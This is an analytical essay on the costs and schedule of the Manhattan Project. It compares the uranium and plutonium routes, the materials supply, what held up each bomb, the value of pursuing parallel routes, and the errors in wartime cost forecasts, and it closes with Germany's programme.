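Hanford's reactors turned a very small part of their natural uranium into plutonium, which chemists then extracted, so nobody had to separate isotopes. The plants still had to be large because of the heat and radiation.

In a reactor, splitting uranium-235 releases the neutrons that turn uranium-238 into plutonium, and every split also gives off heat. Hanford had no use for this heat but had to remove it to keep the reactors from melting. Fermi's first reactor in Chicago had started at half a watt and needed no cooling. Each of the three at Hanford ran at 250 megawatts, 500 million times as much. The design called for 75,000 gallons of water a minute through each reactor, nearly five tonnes a second, so every reactor needed pumping and water-treatment works beside the Columbia River.

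The extraction buildings had to be large because the used fuel was too radioactive for anyone to go near. They were 800 feet long and 80 feet high, and the builders nicknamed them Queen Marys after the ocean liner. Inside, process tanks sat in a row under massive concrete lids. Operators behind thick shielding ran the equipment by remote control, watching it through periscopes and on television screens. Ord calls it the world's first remotely operated plant. Glenn Seaborg's chemists had worked out the extraction with tiny samples, and Hanford had to repeat it on a scale about a billion times larger.

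The danger of an accident also explains why the site was so big. The planners wanted about 225 square miles, with the reactors and chemical plants at least a mile apart, nothing else within four miles of the chemical plants, and towns and main roads several miles further away. Construction accounted for 87% of Hanford's cost. At the estimated running cost of $3.5 million a month, eight years of operation would have cost as much as DuPont spent building it.

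### Why plutonium cost less per bomb

The uranium-235 route produced fewer bombs than the plutonium route and, according to Ord, cost about three times as much. The cost table is consistent with that ratio, with about $1,160 million for everything at Oak Ridge except Clinton Laboratories and $417 million for Hanford and Clinton together. The United States had exploded one uranium bomb and two plutonium bombs by the end of the war, which works out to about $1,160 million for the uranium bomb and $210 million for each plutonium bomb.

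The real difference was smaller than these figures suggest, because all the plants could go on producing and the uranium plants were only just reaching full output. The Hiroshima bomb also had a simple design that used a lot of uranium-235. Wellerstein told a reader that after the test in July 1945, Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that Los Alamos could rework the uranium into several bombs of the type it had developed for plutonium, which needed less material. Groves refused because it would have caused a delay. If he had agreed, the cost of each bomb would have fallen sharply.

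But plutonium would probably still have been cheaper. Running K-25 and Y-12 cost about $18 million a month, five times as much as running Hanford. Enrichment has to separate uranium atoms that differ only slightly in mass, which takes many repetitions, while a reactor makes a new element that chemists can remove in a few operations. Plutonium turned out to be much harder to make into a bomb, however, so extra research at Los Alamos offset some of the saving.

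### Ore, graphite and heavy water

The plants also depended on materials that hardly anyone had wanted before the war. One was uranium, a by-product of ore that companies mined for its radium. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (Andrews, Andrews and Mason, 2021) traces the project's supply of uranium ore, the richest of which came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Edgar Sengier, the director of the company that owned the mine, shipped all its available ore to New York in 1940, as war approached Belgium. About 1,200 tons were on Staten Island when the project needed them.

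The ore then had to go to Canada, because Port Hope, on Lake Ontario, had one of the few refineries in the world that could process it. Port Hope refined all 1,200 tons. The refinery's own mine, at Great Bear Lake in the Arctic, had closed in 1940 and reopened in August 1942 to fill American orders. For the first three years, ore refined at Port Hope provided most of the project's uranium oxide. Some uranium also came from the Colorado Plateau.

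In early 1942 the planners expected to need 150 tons of uranium up to the middle of 1944. By Ord's figures, the plutonium programme alone eventually used about 500 tonnes, compared with about 10 tonnes for a uranium bomb, although plutonium was the cheaper route. It took more uranium because a reactor needs a large mass of it to run at all and converts very little of it into plutonium.

Graphite was common, but the reactors needed it much purer than industry usually made it, because traces of other elements absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Teller (1999), in *Hiroshima*, recalled asking for the government's first $6,000 on Fermi's behalf. He told the officials that Fermi's team worked at a university and did not need paying, but that clean graphite was expensive. The physicist Leo Szilard was furious that Teller had asked for so little. Ord estimates that the whole programme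 used about 2,000 tonnes of graphite. This looks too low, because Gosling gives 1,200 tons for a single reactor of the Hanford design, so three would have taken 3,600 tons.

Heavy water was scarcer still. In 1940 almost the entire world supply, 185 litres, was flown out of Norway on one aircraft to keep it from the Germans. The project paid the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company to adapt its ammonia plant at Trail, in British Columbia, and built three more plants in the United States. Trail's deliveries began in June 1943 at 35 pounds a month and reached the full rate of 1,000 pounds only in December 1944. Canada's first reactor, which started up three days after Japan's formal surrender, contained five tons of heavy water, or ten months of Trail's full output.

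Although the ore was hard to find and the graphite hard to purify, special materials and the heavy water plants together made up only about 7% of the project's spending. Most of the money went on processing the uranium once it had been obtained.

### Did the United States become a factory?

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had doubted that anyone would build such plants. He knew how rare uranium-235 was and how hard it would be to separate. According to Science Musings' *Our family album of the bomb* (1996), he told his American colleagues that they could not make a bomb without turning the entire country into a giant factory. Bohr later escaped from occupied Denmark and saw Los Alamos. He then reminded Teller of his prediction and said "You have done just that", according to a story that Wellerstein qualifies with "reportedly".

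This was a fair compliment, but it overstated the project's scale more than a hundredfold. Even in 1944 the project took only about 0.4% of American GDP, and Oak Ridge never used more than about 0.9% of the country's electricity. At its peak the project employed about one in 500 American workers, and Ord estimates that about 0.9% of the workforce worked on it at some point.

Bohr's prediction makes more sense given the equipment that existed when he made it. To produce the 100 grams a day that the planners wanted from Y-12, the United States would have needed nearly a billion of Nier's instruments, about seven for every American. Lawrence's laboratory reduced the number to 2,000 much larger machines, at least on paper. The size of the American economy also helped make the programme feasible. In a country with a tenth of the output, it would have taken about 4% of GDP in its peak year, in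 the middle of a war.

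## Did the science or the plants decide when the bomb was ready?

The plants took most of the money, but that doesn't prove the project had to wait for them. A new house might need a $20,000 roof and a $200 safety inspection, and if the inspector is busy until June, nobody can move in before then. A project's critical path is the chain of steps in which any delay would delay the whole project. Other steps have some slack, so they can run late without changing the final date. A step was on the critical path if finishing it a month earlier would have made the bomb ready sooner.

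Spending more on a step can also keep it from delaying the whole project. In October 1942 Groves told the scientists in Chicago that time was worth more than money and that a wrong decision was better than none. He then funded several methods of making fissile material in parallel, so that one failure would not stop the project. Some of the enormous sum spent on the plants therefore went toward avoiding delay. Work that more money could not speed up was more likely to hold up the bomb, even if it cost little.

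### The uranium bomb waited for uranium

The Hiroshima bomb used the gun method, which fires one piece of uranium into another to start the chain reaction. Ord considers this part easy compared with the rest of the programme. According to Gosling, Los Alamos froze the design in February 1945, and the scientists trusted it enough to skip a full test.

At that point they had less than half the uranium they needed. *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (Wellerstein, 2025) reconstructs the deliveries from once-secret appendices to the Manhattan District's history. The table below shows Oak Ridge's total shipments to Los Alamos relative to the enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb. The last column shows how long a whole bomb's worth would have taken at the average rate since the previous date (since November 1944 for the first row).

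| Date in 1945 | Bombs' worth shipped so far | Days per bomb at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 0.41 | 320 |
| 25 March | 0.50 | 245 |
| 22 April | 0.60 | 265 |
| 20 May | 0.70 | 301 |
| 17 July | 1.00 | 188 |
| 12 August | 1.26 | 101 |
| 9 September | 1.63 | 76 |
| 2 December | 3.19 | 53 |
| 30 December | 4.00 | 35 |

The enrichment plants determined when the Hiroshima bomb was ready. Oak Ridge had shipped enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 17 July, about five months after Los Alamos settled the design, and the bomb destroyed Hiroshima twenty days later. Had the uranium arrived a month earlier, the bomb would probably have been ready a month earlier, but finishing the design sooner would not have helped.

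Wellerstein estimates that there would not have been enough uranium for a second bomb of the same type until mid-September, although the figures in the table point to the end of that month.

K-25, the most expensive plant, did little to speed up the first bomb. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) reported on 23 April that the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, had so far done the enrichment on its own and that the project was only beginning to combine it with the other two methods. By then Oak Ridge had shipped 60% of the uranium for the first bomb. At the rate of the previous four weeks, the rest would have taken until about 5 August. K-25 and S-50, which together took 28% of the project's money, therefore seem to have brought the first uranium bomb forward by only about three weeks.

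This is a rough estimate. Y-12 was improving anyway, which would make the gain smaller, but Gosling mentions that Y-12 received a little enriched uranium from the other plants during the winter, which would make the gain larger. K-25 did much more for the bombs that would have followed. By December, Oak Ridge was producing uranium more than seven times as fast as in April.

### The missing barrier

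K-25 contributed so late largely because, for much of its construction, nobody knew how to make its most important part, a porous barrier with millions of microscopic holes. Groves ordered construction to begin anyway. According to Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history collection, the builders had finished a third of the plant before anyone solved the problem.

At the start of 1944 the manufacturers still could not make barrier of good enough quality. The only alternative was to make so much that the small proportion meeting the specifications would be enough. Groves ordered a crash programme. Columbia University, the design firm Kellex and the operator Union Carbide all ran large research efforts and contributed to the eventual solution.

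By the middle of the year even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it and wanted the Americans to expand Y-12 instead. Lawrence argued that Y-12 offered the only chance of a bomb by 1945. But the problems with the barrier also affected Y-12. Because K-25 would at first supply only slightly enriched uranium, Y-12's designers had to rework its first-stage machines to accept it.

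The barrier was a research problem because nobody knew how to make the material, and a manufacturing problem because a few good samples would have been useless. The cost table cannot separate the two. If the barrier had been ready a year earlier, K-25 could have started enriching uranium sooner, and the Hiroshima bomb might well have been ready sooner. The uranium bomb was therefore held up by a plant that depended on solving a scientific problem first.

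### The plutonium gun fails

Los Alamos had planned to use the gun method for plutonium too. Two plutonium guns arrived in March 1944 and worked in field tests, but the plutonium turned out to be unsuitable. Inside a reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously and gives off neutrons. These would start the chain reaction before the gun had brought the pieces fully together, and the bomb would fizzle.

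Glenn Seaborg had warned that this might happen, but confirming it required plutonium from a working reactor, which the pilot reactor at Clinton supplied. The physicist Emilio Segrè's experiments began to cast doubt on the plutonium gun that spring, and further measurements in July confirmed the problem (Carr, 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). The project's leaders abandoned the gun on 17 July.

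The only remaining way to use plutonium was implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of the metal until a chain reaction can start. Implosion had been a low priority until late 1943. On 20 July 1944 Oppenheimer told his senior staff that "all possible priority should be given to the implosion program", and in August he reorganised the laboratory around it. Hanford took 21% of the project's money and the laboratory only 4%, but if the laboratory could not make implosion work, Hanford's plutonium would be useless for the war.

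### The reactor that stopped

Ten weeks later the plutonium supply was also in danger. The design of the first Hanford reactor rested on very little research, most of it barely a year old, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *Hanford B Reactor*. The reactor started up shortly after midnight on 27 September 1944 and reached a higher power than any earlier chain reaction. After three hours the power began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th the reaction had stopped. By the next morning the reaction had restarted, climbed to its earlier level and begun to fall again.

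Xenon-135, a gas that builds up as uranium splits, caused the shutdown by absorbing too many neutrons for the chain reaction to continue. Once the reaction stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could start again. Earlier reactors, including the pilot reactor at Clinton, had run at too low a power for anyone to notice the effect.

More uranium would give the reactor enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. There was room for it because DuPont's engineers had added about 500 fuel tubes to the original design, although some of the scientists complained that the company was being too cautious. The finished reactor had 2,004 tubes, according to the Department of Energy (2020), about a third more than in the original design.

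The extra third of tubes that DuPont added was only just enough. The magazine Physics Today reports that the reactor reached a steady output with about 1,950 tubes in use. If DuPont had added only a quarter, the reactor would have been about 70 tubes short. Adding more later would have been very hard, because radiation made many parts of a reactor inaccessible once it had run, and the second reactor was already half built.

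Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the spare capacity. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room* names George Graves of DuPont and reproduces a comic poem in which Graves demands "stuff to spare" in case the "longhairs" (the scientists) have missed something. Physics Today credits an engineer called Worthington and describes a margin of one third as normal in chemical engineering at the time. Neither man had predicted the xenon. The engineers were used to building plants whose chemistry they did not fully understand, and they allowed for surprises.

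The reactor discharged its first irradiated uranium on Christmas Day 1944 and reached full power in February 1945, according to the Hanford Site's *B Reactor*. Physicists identified the xenon, but they could act quickly only because the tubes were already there.

### The plutonium bomb waited for implosion

Wellerstein had to read his plutonium figures off graphs, so they are less exact than his uranium figures. By his figures, Los Alamos had received only about a tenth of a bomb's worth of plutonium by 18 April 1945. It had enough for one bomb by 30 May, two by 27 June and three by 1 August.

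Implosion was not ready when enough plutonium for the first bomb arrived. Los Alamos had approved a design in March and planned a test for 4 July. In the April memorandum, Groves wrote that scientific difficulties had ended his hopes of having an implosion bomb in late spring. The test took place on 16 July, nearly seven weeks after there was enough plutonium for it.

The last days before the test suggest that the scientists needed much of that time. Los Alamos wanted to try a complete device without plutonium first, but it did not have enough good explosive castings for both the trial and the real test. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the explosives, spent most of a night repairing flawed ones with a dental drill. The trial, on 14 July, at first seemed to show that the bomb would fail. Kistiakowsky bet Oppenheimer a month's salary against ten dollars that it would work. Hans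 Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, rechecked the data and concluded that it probably would.

The first plutonium bomb therefore had to wait for implosion, but plutonium production was only a few weeks ahead. Seven weeks overstates the gap, because chemists and metallurgists still had to turn the plutonium from Hanford into metal of the right shape. The scientific difficulties also increased the amount of plutonium each bomb needed, and Groves did not expect to have enough for a test until early July. Diplomacy affected the date too, because Groves insisted on a test by July 16 so that President Harry Truman would know whether the bomb worked when he met Stalin at Potsdam.

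The failure of the plutonium gun in July 1944 caused a crisis, but it may have delayed the project little or not at all. As Carr notes, a gun needs more fissile material than implosion. If a gun had needed twice as much plutonium as the implosion bomb, Los Alamos would not have had enough until 27 June 1945, and if it had needed three times as much, not until 1 August. These delivery dates make it doubtful that the gun was "a shortcut to the bomb", as Gosling describes it.

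After the test, the timing depended more on the supply of plutonium and the work of making it into bombs. The test had used a bomb's worth of plutonium, which took about four weeks to replace at June's delivery rate. Plutonium had been so scarce that the project ordered a 214-ton steel vessel to catch it if the test failed. The project dropped that plan only in March, when output and confidence were rising. On 10 August, Groves (1945) told General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, that the next implosion bomb would be ready for use after 17 or 18 August, because the project had gained four days in manufacture.

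In April, Groves hoped to have a new implosion bomb every ten days from late August. By Wellerstein's figures, Hanford produced enough plutonium for about two bombs a month in August and September, and reached the rate Groves wanted only in October.

Having more than one or two bombs mattered to the scientists too. Norman Ramsey, a physicist at Los Alamos, wrote in a memorandum that uranium bombs would be available so rarely that their military effect would probably be small. Carr goes further and calls the Hiroshima bomb "little more than a one-off gimmick".

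Oppenheimer proposed reworking the Hiroshima bomb's uranium into several implosion bombs, which implies that implosion could also have eased the uranium shortage. If that uranium had been enough for just two implosion bombs, Oak Ridge had shipped enough for the first by 25 March 1945, almost four months before it had enough for the gun-type bomb. The uranium bomb therefore had to wait for the plants partly because Los Alamos had not yet mastered a design that used less uranium.

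### Insight and grind

Ord distinguishes insight, which depends on a few very talented people, from grind, which money can buy. This distinction helps explain why the most expensive work did not always take the longest. According to Ord, the uranium bomb was simple in concept but needed an extraordinary amount of grind, while the hardest parts of the plutonium bomb were conceptual and technical.

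Ord argues that the accounts understate how difficult the insight was, because scientists were cheap but hard to replace. One of Wellerstein's readers similarly points out that in 1941 the reserves of all the world's central banks could not have bought a gram of plutonium.

Los Alamos became seriously short of scientists in the autumn of 1944, when implosion needed many more physicists. James Conant sent the laboratory as many scientists as Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare. By then the Chicago scientists were mostly consulting for DuPont, since the plants they had helped design were nearly complete. This worked because one part of the project needed fewer scientists just as another needed more. If the reactors and implosion had both been in trouble in 1943, moving people to help one would have delayed the other.

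Ord also thinks implosion probably could not have been ready in time without Kistiakowsky, Edward Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann. That is hard to prove, because others might have had the same ideas. But von Neumann's visit in late 1943 persuaded Oppenheimer to take implosion seriously more than six months before the gun design failed. Without that head start, the plutonium might have sat unused for much longer than seven weeks.

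Scientific insight is also harder to schedule than production. On 7 August 1944 Groves promised Marshall a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945, and the Army used one on 6 August. He also expected implosion bombs between April and June 1945 if the experiments went well, but the first test came in mid-July. The uranium forecast was partly lucky. When Groves made it, Y-12 was unreliable and K-25 still had no usable barrier, and Gosling thinks only the most optimistic people on the project would have agreed with him. By April 1945, uranium was arriving regularly enough for Groves to repeat that date with some confidence. In the same memorandum, he predicted that the implosion bomb would have the force of 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT. The official estimate for the July test is now 21,000 tons.

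Wellerstein describes the Manhattan Project as arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. His main evidence is that almost three quarters of the money went on building a system for producing weapons rather than on making three bombs. That share alone is weak evidence of what delayed the bomb. His later work on the uranium deliveries is better evidence, because it shows that a design was finished five months before the material for it was ready. But "industrial production" is a broad label for work that included inventing the barrier and finding out why a reactor had stopped.

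Oppenheimer's view in 1945, that the bomb needed scientists but that scientists alone could not have made it, is consistent with both arguments. If science and industry were both indispensable, credit can't be divided between them according to their budgets, since there would have been no bomb without either one. Oppenheimer was even more modest about the scientists' work when he told senators that year, as Time reported, that what happened during the war "was not science" but a "frantic and rather ruthless exploitation of the known". That fairly describes most of the work on the gun bomb, but it is too modest about implosion, which nobody at Los Alamos knew how to achieve when the laboratory opened, and about the barrier, which nobody knew how to make when Groves ordered K-25.

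## How much would better knowledge have saved?

If the research had cost nothing, the Manhattan Project would still have cost more than $1.7 billion. Suppose that thinking accounts for a share s of a project's cost and becomes k times cheaper, while everything else stays fixed. The cost then falls to this fraction of the original:

(1 − s) + s/k

Scientific costs were 9% of the project's spending, so s is 0.09. Research at half the price would have cut the total by 4.5%, research at a tenth of the price by 8.1%, and free research by 9%, or $171 million. Even if a tenth of the industrial spending was for research, free research would have saved only 18%. Computer engineers call the same formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

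In practice, leaders who knew more would also have built different plants. K-25, Y-12 and Hanford each cost more than twice as much as all the research.

### Why the leaders paid for several routes

In May 1942 James Conant told Vannevar Bush that five methods of making fissile material looked about equally likely to succeed. Three enriched uranium, and two made plutonium in reactors, one using graphite and the other heavy water. Taking all five into production would have meant committing $500 million, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report).

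Conant did not want to choose among the methods because unforeseeable delays might make one take six months or a year longer than another. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes his warning that anyone who discarded some of the methods might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Conant thought the Germans could be as much as a year ahead and that a delay of three months might be fatal, since a dozen bombs on England might make an invasion possible. According to Hershberg, in *Conant & the Bomb*, he also feared that scientists whose method was dropped might complain to the public, or at least to the country's top physicists.

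The planners hoped to cut the list to one or two methods within six months, but by December they had dropped only the centrifuge. Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), sent to Roosevelt that month, includes the findings of a committee of industrial engineers who had just reviewed the remaining methods.

The engineers gave gaseous diffusion the best overall chance of success. It would make uranium-235, which physicists were at least 95% sure would explode, so the project could still produce a bomb if plutonium turned out to be useless. Reactors, which would make plutonium, might lead to a bomb soonest, and they offered another route if nobody could separate isotopes on a large scale. The electromagnetic method looked impractical for full production, but a small plant could quickly supply enough uranium-235 for the physicists to measure its properties.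 Heavy water was a backup in case graphite reactors worked poorly.

Conant had the most doubts about plutonium, which nobody had yet produced in visible quantities. Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium work in Chicago, wrote to him that now was the time for faith. Conant replied that they needed "works" instead.

The engineers' ranking was a poor guide to which methods would supply the first bombs. Gaseous diffusion, their favourite, contributed little to the Hiroshima bomb, while the electromagnetic method did most of the enrichment. Britain's MAUD Committee had judged no better. In 1941, according to Gosling, it dismissed plutonium, the electromagnetic method, thermal diffusion and the centrifuge, and backed gaseous diffusion alone. If the Americans had followed that advice, they would almost certainly have had no bomb in the summer of 1945.

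Trying several methods at once can even save money. The economist Richard Nelson showed this with an invented example about fighter aircraft, which *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells and extends. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. A design has a 40% chance of turning out to be good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months.

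| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, because it gives a better chance of finding a good design. Building them one after another is cheaper still, but it is the slowest of the three strategies, and the leaders of the Manhattan Project believed they were in a race and could not wait.

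Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommends developing competing designs in parallel most clearly where prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. The saving depends on dropping the worse design after the prototype stage. The Manhattan Project could not save money this way because it skipped most of its pilot plants to save time, and so paid for full-size factories before it knew which ones it needed.

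### The bill with hindsight

By August 1945 the project's leaders knew that the plutonium route worked. If they had known this in 1942, they could have done without K-25, Y-12 and S-50, the headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge, and the heavy water plants. Removing those lines from the cost table leaves $701 million, or 37% of the total. The table below compares this with the savings from other kinds of knowledge.

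| What the planners know in 1942 | What they leave out | Remaining cost ($ million) | Share of actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite reactors will work | Heavy water plants | 1,862.8 | 98.6% |
| All the research results, but not which plants they can omit | Scientific costs | 1,718.9 | 91.0% |
| The uranium gun bomb will work | Hanford, Clinton Laboratories, heavy water plants | 1,445.8 | 76.5% |
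| K-25 will be late | K-25 and S-50 | 1,361.8 | 72.1% |
| The plutonium bomb will work | K-25, Y-12, S-50, Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities, heavy water plants | 701.4 | 37.1% |

Knowing that plutonium would work would have saved $1,188 million, seven times as much as would have been saved if research had cost nothing. This knowledge need not have delayed the first explosion, because the bomb tested in July 1945 used plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb also used plutonium, but the Army would have had only one bomb to drop by 9 August instead of two.

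The figure of $701 million is approximate. It includes research on enrichment and some overhead that a plutonium project would not have needed. Removing half of the research line and half of the overhead would lower the estimate to 34% of the actual total. But Clinton Laboratories was at Oak Ridge and must have used some of the site's utilities. Including the whole line for headquarters and utilities would raise the estimate to 45%, which is certainly too high.

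A bigger difficulty is that the planners would have needed to be sure that large reactors would run, that chemists could extract plutonium by remote control, and that implosion would work. When Roosevelt approved the plants in December 1942, the only reactor in the world had been running for less than a month. The first reactor at Hanford stopped unexpectedly in September 1944, by which time the Army had already spent more than half of what it would spend by the end of 1945. Implosion remained in doubt until the test, by which time the Army had spent about 87% of that total.

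Knowing only part of this could have done harm. Ord suggests that if the planners had foreseen the failure of the plutonium gun, they might have given up on plutonium, the cheaper route, because implosion looked so difficult. Lenfle points out that neither route was working in the spring of 1944, and anyone who had to cancel one would have had good reasons to cancel either.

The uranium plants may therefore have been sensible insurance, even though the project could have managed without them. The $1,188 million would have paid for only about six days of the war. If the planners saw a one-in-ten chance of plutonium failing, the insurance would have paid for itself in money alone as long as uranium bombs would then have shortened the war by about two months. Conant expected far more than that to depend on who had the bomb first.

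### How far the forecasts missed

Frisch and Peierls (1940), the first people to describe a practical uranium bomb, told the British government in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that they had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate its cost reliably. They added that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive".

A year later the MAUD Committee (1941) estimated that a gaseous diffusion plant would cost £5 million, or $20 million, and deliver the material for a first bomb by the end of 1943. The committee saw nothing "unduly difficult" in the chemical engineering. It assumed the plant would use existing types of fine gauze as its barrier, and thought a little development would make the plant smaller and cheaper. But in 1944 American manufacturers were still struggling to make a usable barrier, and Oak Ridge did not ship enough uranium for a bomb until July 1945.

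Ord finds that the committee underestimated the plant's cost by a factor of more than 40, comparing its $20 million estimate with the $870 million construction cost of the three enrichment plants and the headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge. Ord describes the proposed British plant as making ten bombs a year, but the committee's own figure was three a month, or 36 a year. The American plants were making about six a year when the war ended. For each bomb of annual output, the committee had expected to spend about $560,000 on construction, while the Americans spent $145 million, about 260 times as much.

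Part of that gap comes from the size of the bomb. The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much uranium-235 as the committee had allowed for, so six American bombs a year needed about as much as 30 to 36 bombs of the British design. Per unit of uranium produced, construction cost 44 to 52 times the forecast. Ord's factor of 40 is therefore roughly right for the plants, despite the mistake about their output.

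The forecast of running costs is harder to judge. Ord puts the committee's figure at $1.4 million a bomb and the actual cost at $97 million, about 70 times higher. His figure for the committee seems to assume ten bombs a year. According to *Tube Alloys*, an online encyclopedia article on the British programme, the committee expected to spend £1.5 million a year on running the plant and £2 million on uranium and other materials. At 36 bombs a year, that is about $390,000 a bomb, which would make the actual cost about 250 times higher than the forecast.

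But the $97 million figure is unfair to the American side because it spreads the plants' startup costs over only three bombs. In December 1945 Oak Ridge was shipping a bomb's worth of uranium every 35 days, and K-25 and Y-12 cost about $18 million a month to run. That makes about $21 million a bomb, a little over 50 times the British forecast.

Bush had another seventeen months of research to draw on, and his engineers had built factories before. For the four kinds of plant, the next table gives plant costs as the actual costs, because the forecasts were for construction.

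| Item | Forecast, December 1942 ($ million) | Actual cost ($ million) | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant | 150 | 458.3 | 3.1 |
| Plutonium plant | 100 | 339.7 | 3.4 |
| Electromagnetic plant | 10 | 300.6 | 30 |
| Heavy water plants | 20 | 15.8 | 0.8 |
| Everything else, including operation | 120 | 775.2 | 6.5 |
| **Whole programme** | **400** | **1,889.6** | **4.7** |

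Bush warned that nobody could estimate the total "even approximately". His figures for the two largest plants were too low by a factor of about three, but they were much closer than the MAUD Committee's.

The forecast for the electromagnetic plant seems to contain a simple mistake. The engineers on the review committee priced a pilot plant of 110 machines at $10 million. They also calculated that making a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would take at least 22,000 machines, so the pilot plant would make about five grams a day. The summary of Bush's report gives the same $10 million price for a plant that would make 100 grams a day, which would have needed 2,200 machines and, at the same price per machine, $200 million. Two thirds of the cost of building Y-12 was therefore predictable from figures in the report itself, although the summary did say that the plant would probably grow.

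Bush predicted the date much more accurately than the cost. He thought there was a good chance that the project would be producing bombs by mid-1945, and the first test came on 16 July. This would make sense if Groves kept to the timetable by spending more whenever something went wrong. Wellerstein adds that secrecy hid the overruns, since Congress could not examine the budget.

### Physics errors and engineering errors

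The most expensive mistake in the physics was about how much fissile material a bomb needed. In November 1941 the highest estimate from Compton's committee was fifty times the lowest, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information. The committee's highest cost estimate was only twice its lowest, even though the cost of the plants depended on the amount of material.

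Groves discovered the problem in October 1942, when he asked the scientists in Chicago how accurate their latest figure was. He expected them to say within 25% or 50%, and was horrified to hear that it was within a factor of ten. In his memoirs, which Lenfle quotes, he compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anything between ten and a thousand guests. Between June and December 1942, the planned size of the bomb grew by a factor of two and a half to three, which Bush gave as one reason his cost estimate had gone up.

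The errors in engineering were larger. The MAUD Committee estimated that a diffusion plant making a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost $20 million, and Bush estimated $150 million. K-25 then cost $458 million to build, even though its designers had left out the upper part of the chain. The physics of diffusion stayed the same, but the estimates rose as engineers learned what it would take to make the barrier, the pumps and everything else in such quantities. By contrast, Ord judges that the MAUD Committee's forecast of the explosion was very close, once adjusted for the amount of uranium in the bomb.

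Two surprises in physics, xenon at Hanford and plutonium-240 at Los Alamos, endangered the plutonium bomb without being very expensive. DuPont's spare tubes were already in place at Hanford, and all of Los Alamos took only 4% of the project's money. Better knowledge of physics would have made the project less likely to fail. But to make it much cheaper, the planners also needed to know how well each plant would work, which they could learn only by building at least part of it.

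### Uncertainty, haste and what was left

About 63% of the bill, or $1,188 million, went to plants that a plutonium project could have left out. Planners spent this money because they were both uncertain which route would work and in a hurry. The sum can't be sensibly divided between uncertainty and haste, because each made the other more expensive. If planners had been certain that plutonium would work, they could have hurried without paying for the uranium plants, and if they had been willing to wait, they could have tried one route and built the other only if the first failed.

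If the project's leaders had given plutonium an even chance of working, they could have built Hanford first for $701 million, with a 50% chance of having to spend another $1,161 million on uranium. The expected cost is about $1.28 billion, some $600 million less than the project actually cost. But if the plutonium test in July 1945 had failed, the first uranium bomb would have arrived around the end of 1947, because Oak Ridge took 29 months from the start of construction to ship enough uranium for one.

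The remaining $701 million includes $171 million of scientific costs, most of which the planners could have avoided if they had also had all the results of that research in 1942. Removing all of these costs leaves $531 million, or 28% of the actual total, for Hanford, raw materials and overhead. This removes slightly too much, since somebody would still have had to make the plutonium into bombs. Even with everything known in 1945, the project would therefore have cost between 28% and 37% of the actual total, or roughly a third.

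Haste accounts for part of even that third. One reactor could have made as much plutonium as three if the Army had waited about three times as long, and a slower schedule would have needed fewer builders at once. The planners already knew this in 1942, so better knowledge would not have helped, and saving the money would have meant accepting a later bomb.

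## How did countries fare that had the science but not the plants?

Germany, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union also studied the atomic bomb during the war, but none of them built plants to produce fissile material before the war ended. Their physicists had read the same papers on fission in 1939 and 1940 as the Americans. The results of their programmes give some idea of how far a country could get with the science but not the factories, although the four countries' wartime circumstances were very different.

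### Germany

The German army took over uranium research in September 1939, a month before Roosevelt set up his committee, but the work stayed small. According to the historian Mark Walker, a few dozen scientists studied isotope separation and built model reactors. In all, the project probably employed about 1,000 people, an estimate that the historian David Holloway mentions in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the project's budget for the whole war at 10 million marks. That was $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, half of what Y-12 spent on electricity.

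In December 1941, with its advance stalled outside Moscow, the German army began to drop research that would not help in the current war. Reed writes that Erich Schumann, who oversaw the uranium work, told the institutes they could continue only if they were certain of an application "in the foreseeable future". The scientists expected isotope separation to take at least five years, according to DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* Walker (2024) writes in *Selling Uranium* that a review that winter made it clear Germany could not produce atomic bombs in time to influence the war. The army then handed the project to a civilian agency, the Reich Research Council.

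In June 1942 Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, asked Werner Heisenberg, the uranium project's leading physicist, what he needed. Heisenberg told him that Germany could not enrich uranium on a large scale, and asked for so little money that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. Speer backed the V-2 rocket instead. It cost 2 billion marks, 200 times as much as the uranium project, and used some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers, a third of whom died.

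Germany could therefore find money and labour for a very large project. At 2.5 marks to the dollar, Hanford would have cost just under a billion marks, half as much as the V-2. Popp and colleagues say that Oak Ridge cost three times as much as the V-2, but at their own exchange rate it cost one and a half times as much. Electricity would not have ruled out enrichment either, since Oak Ridge's peak use was equal to about 3% of Germany's supply in 1943.

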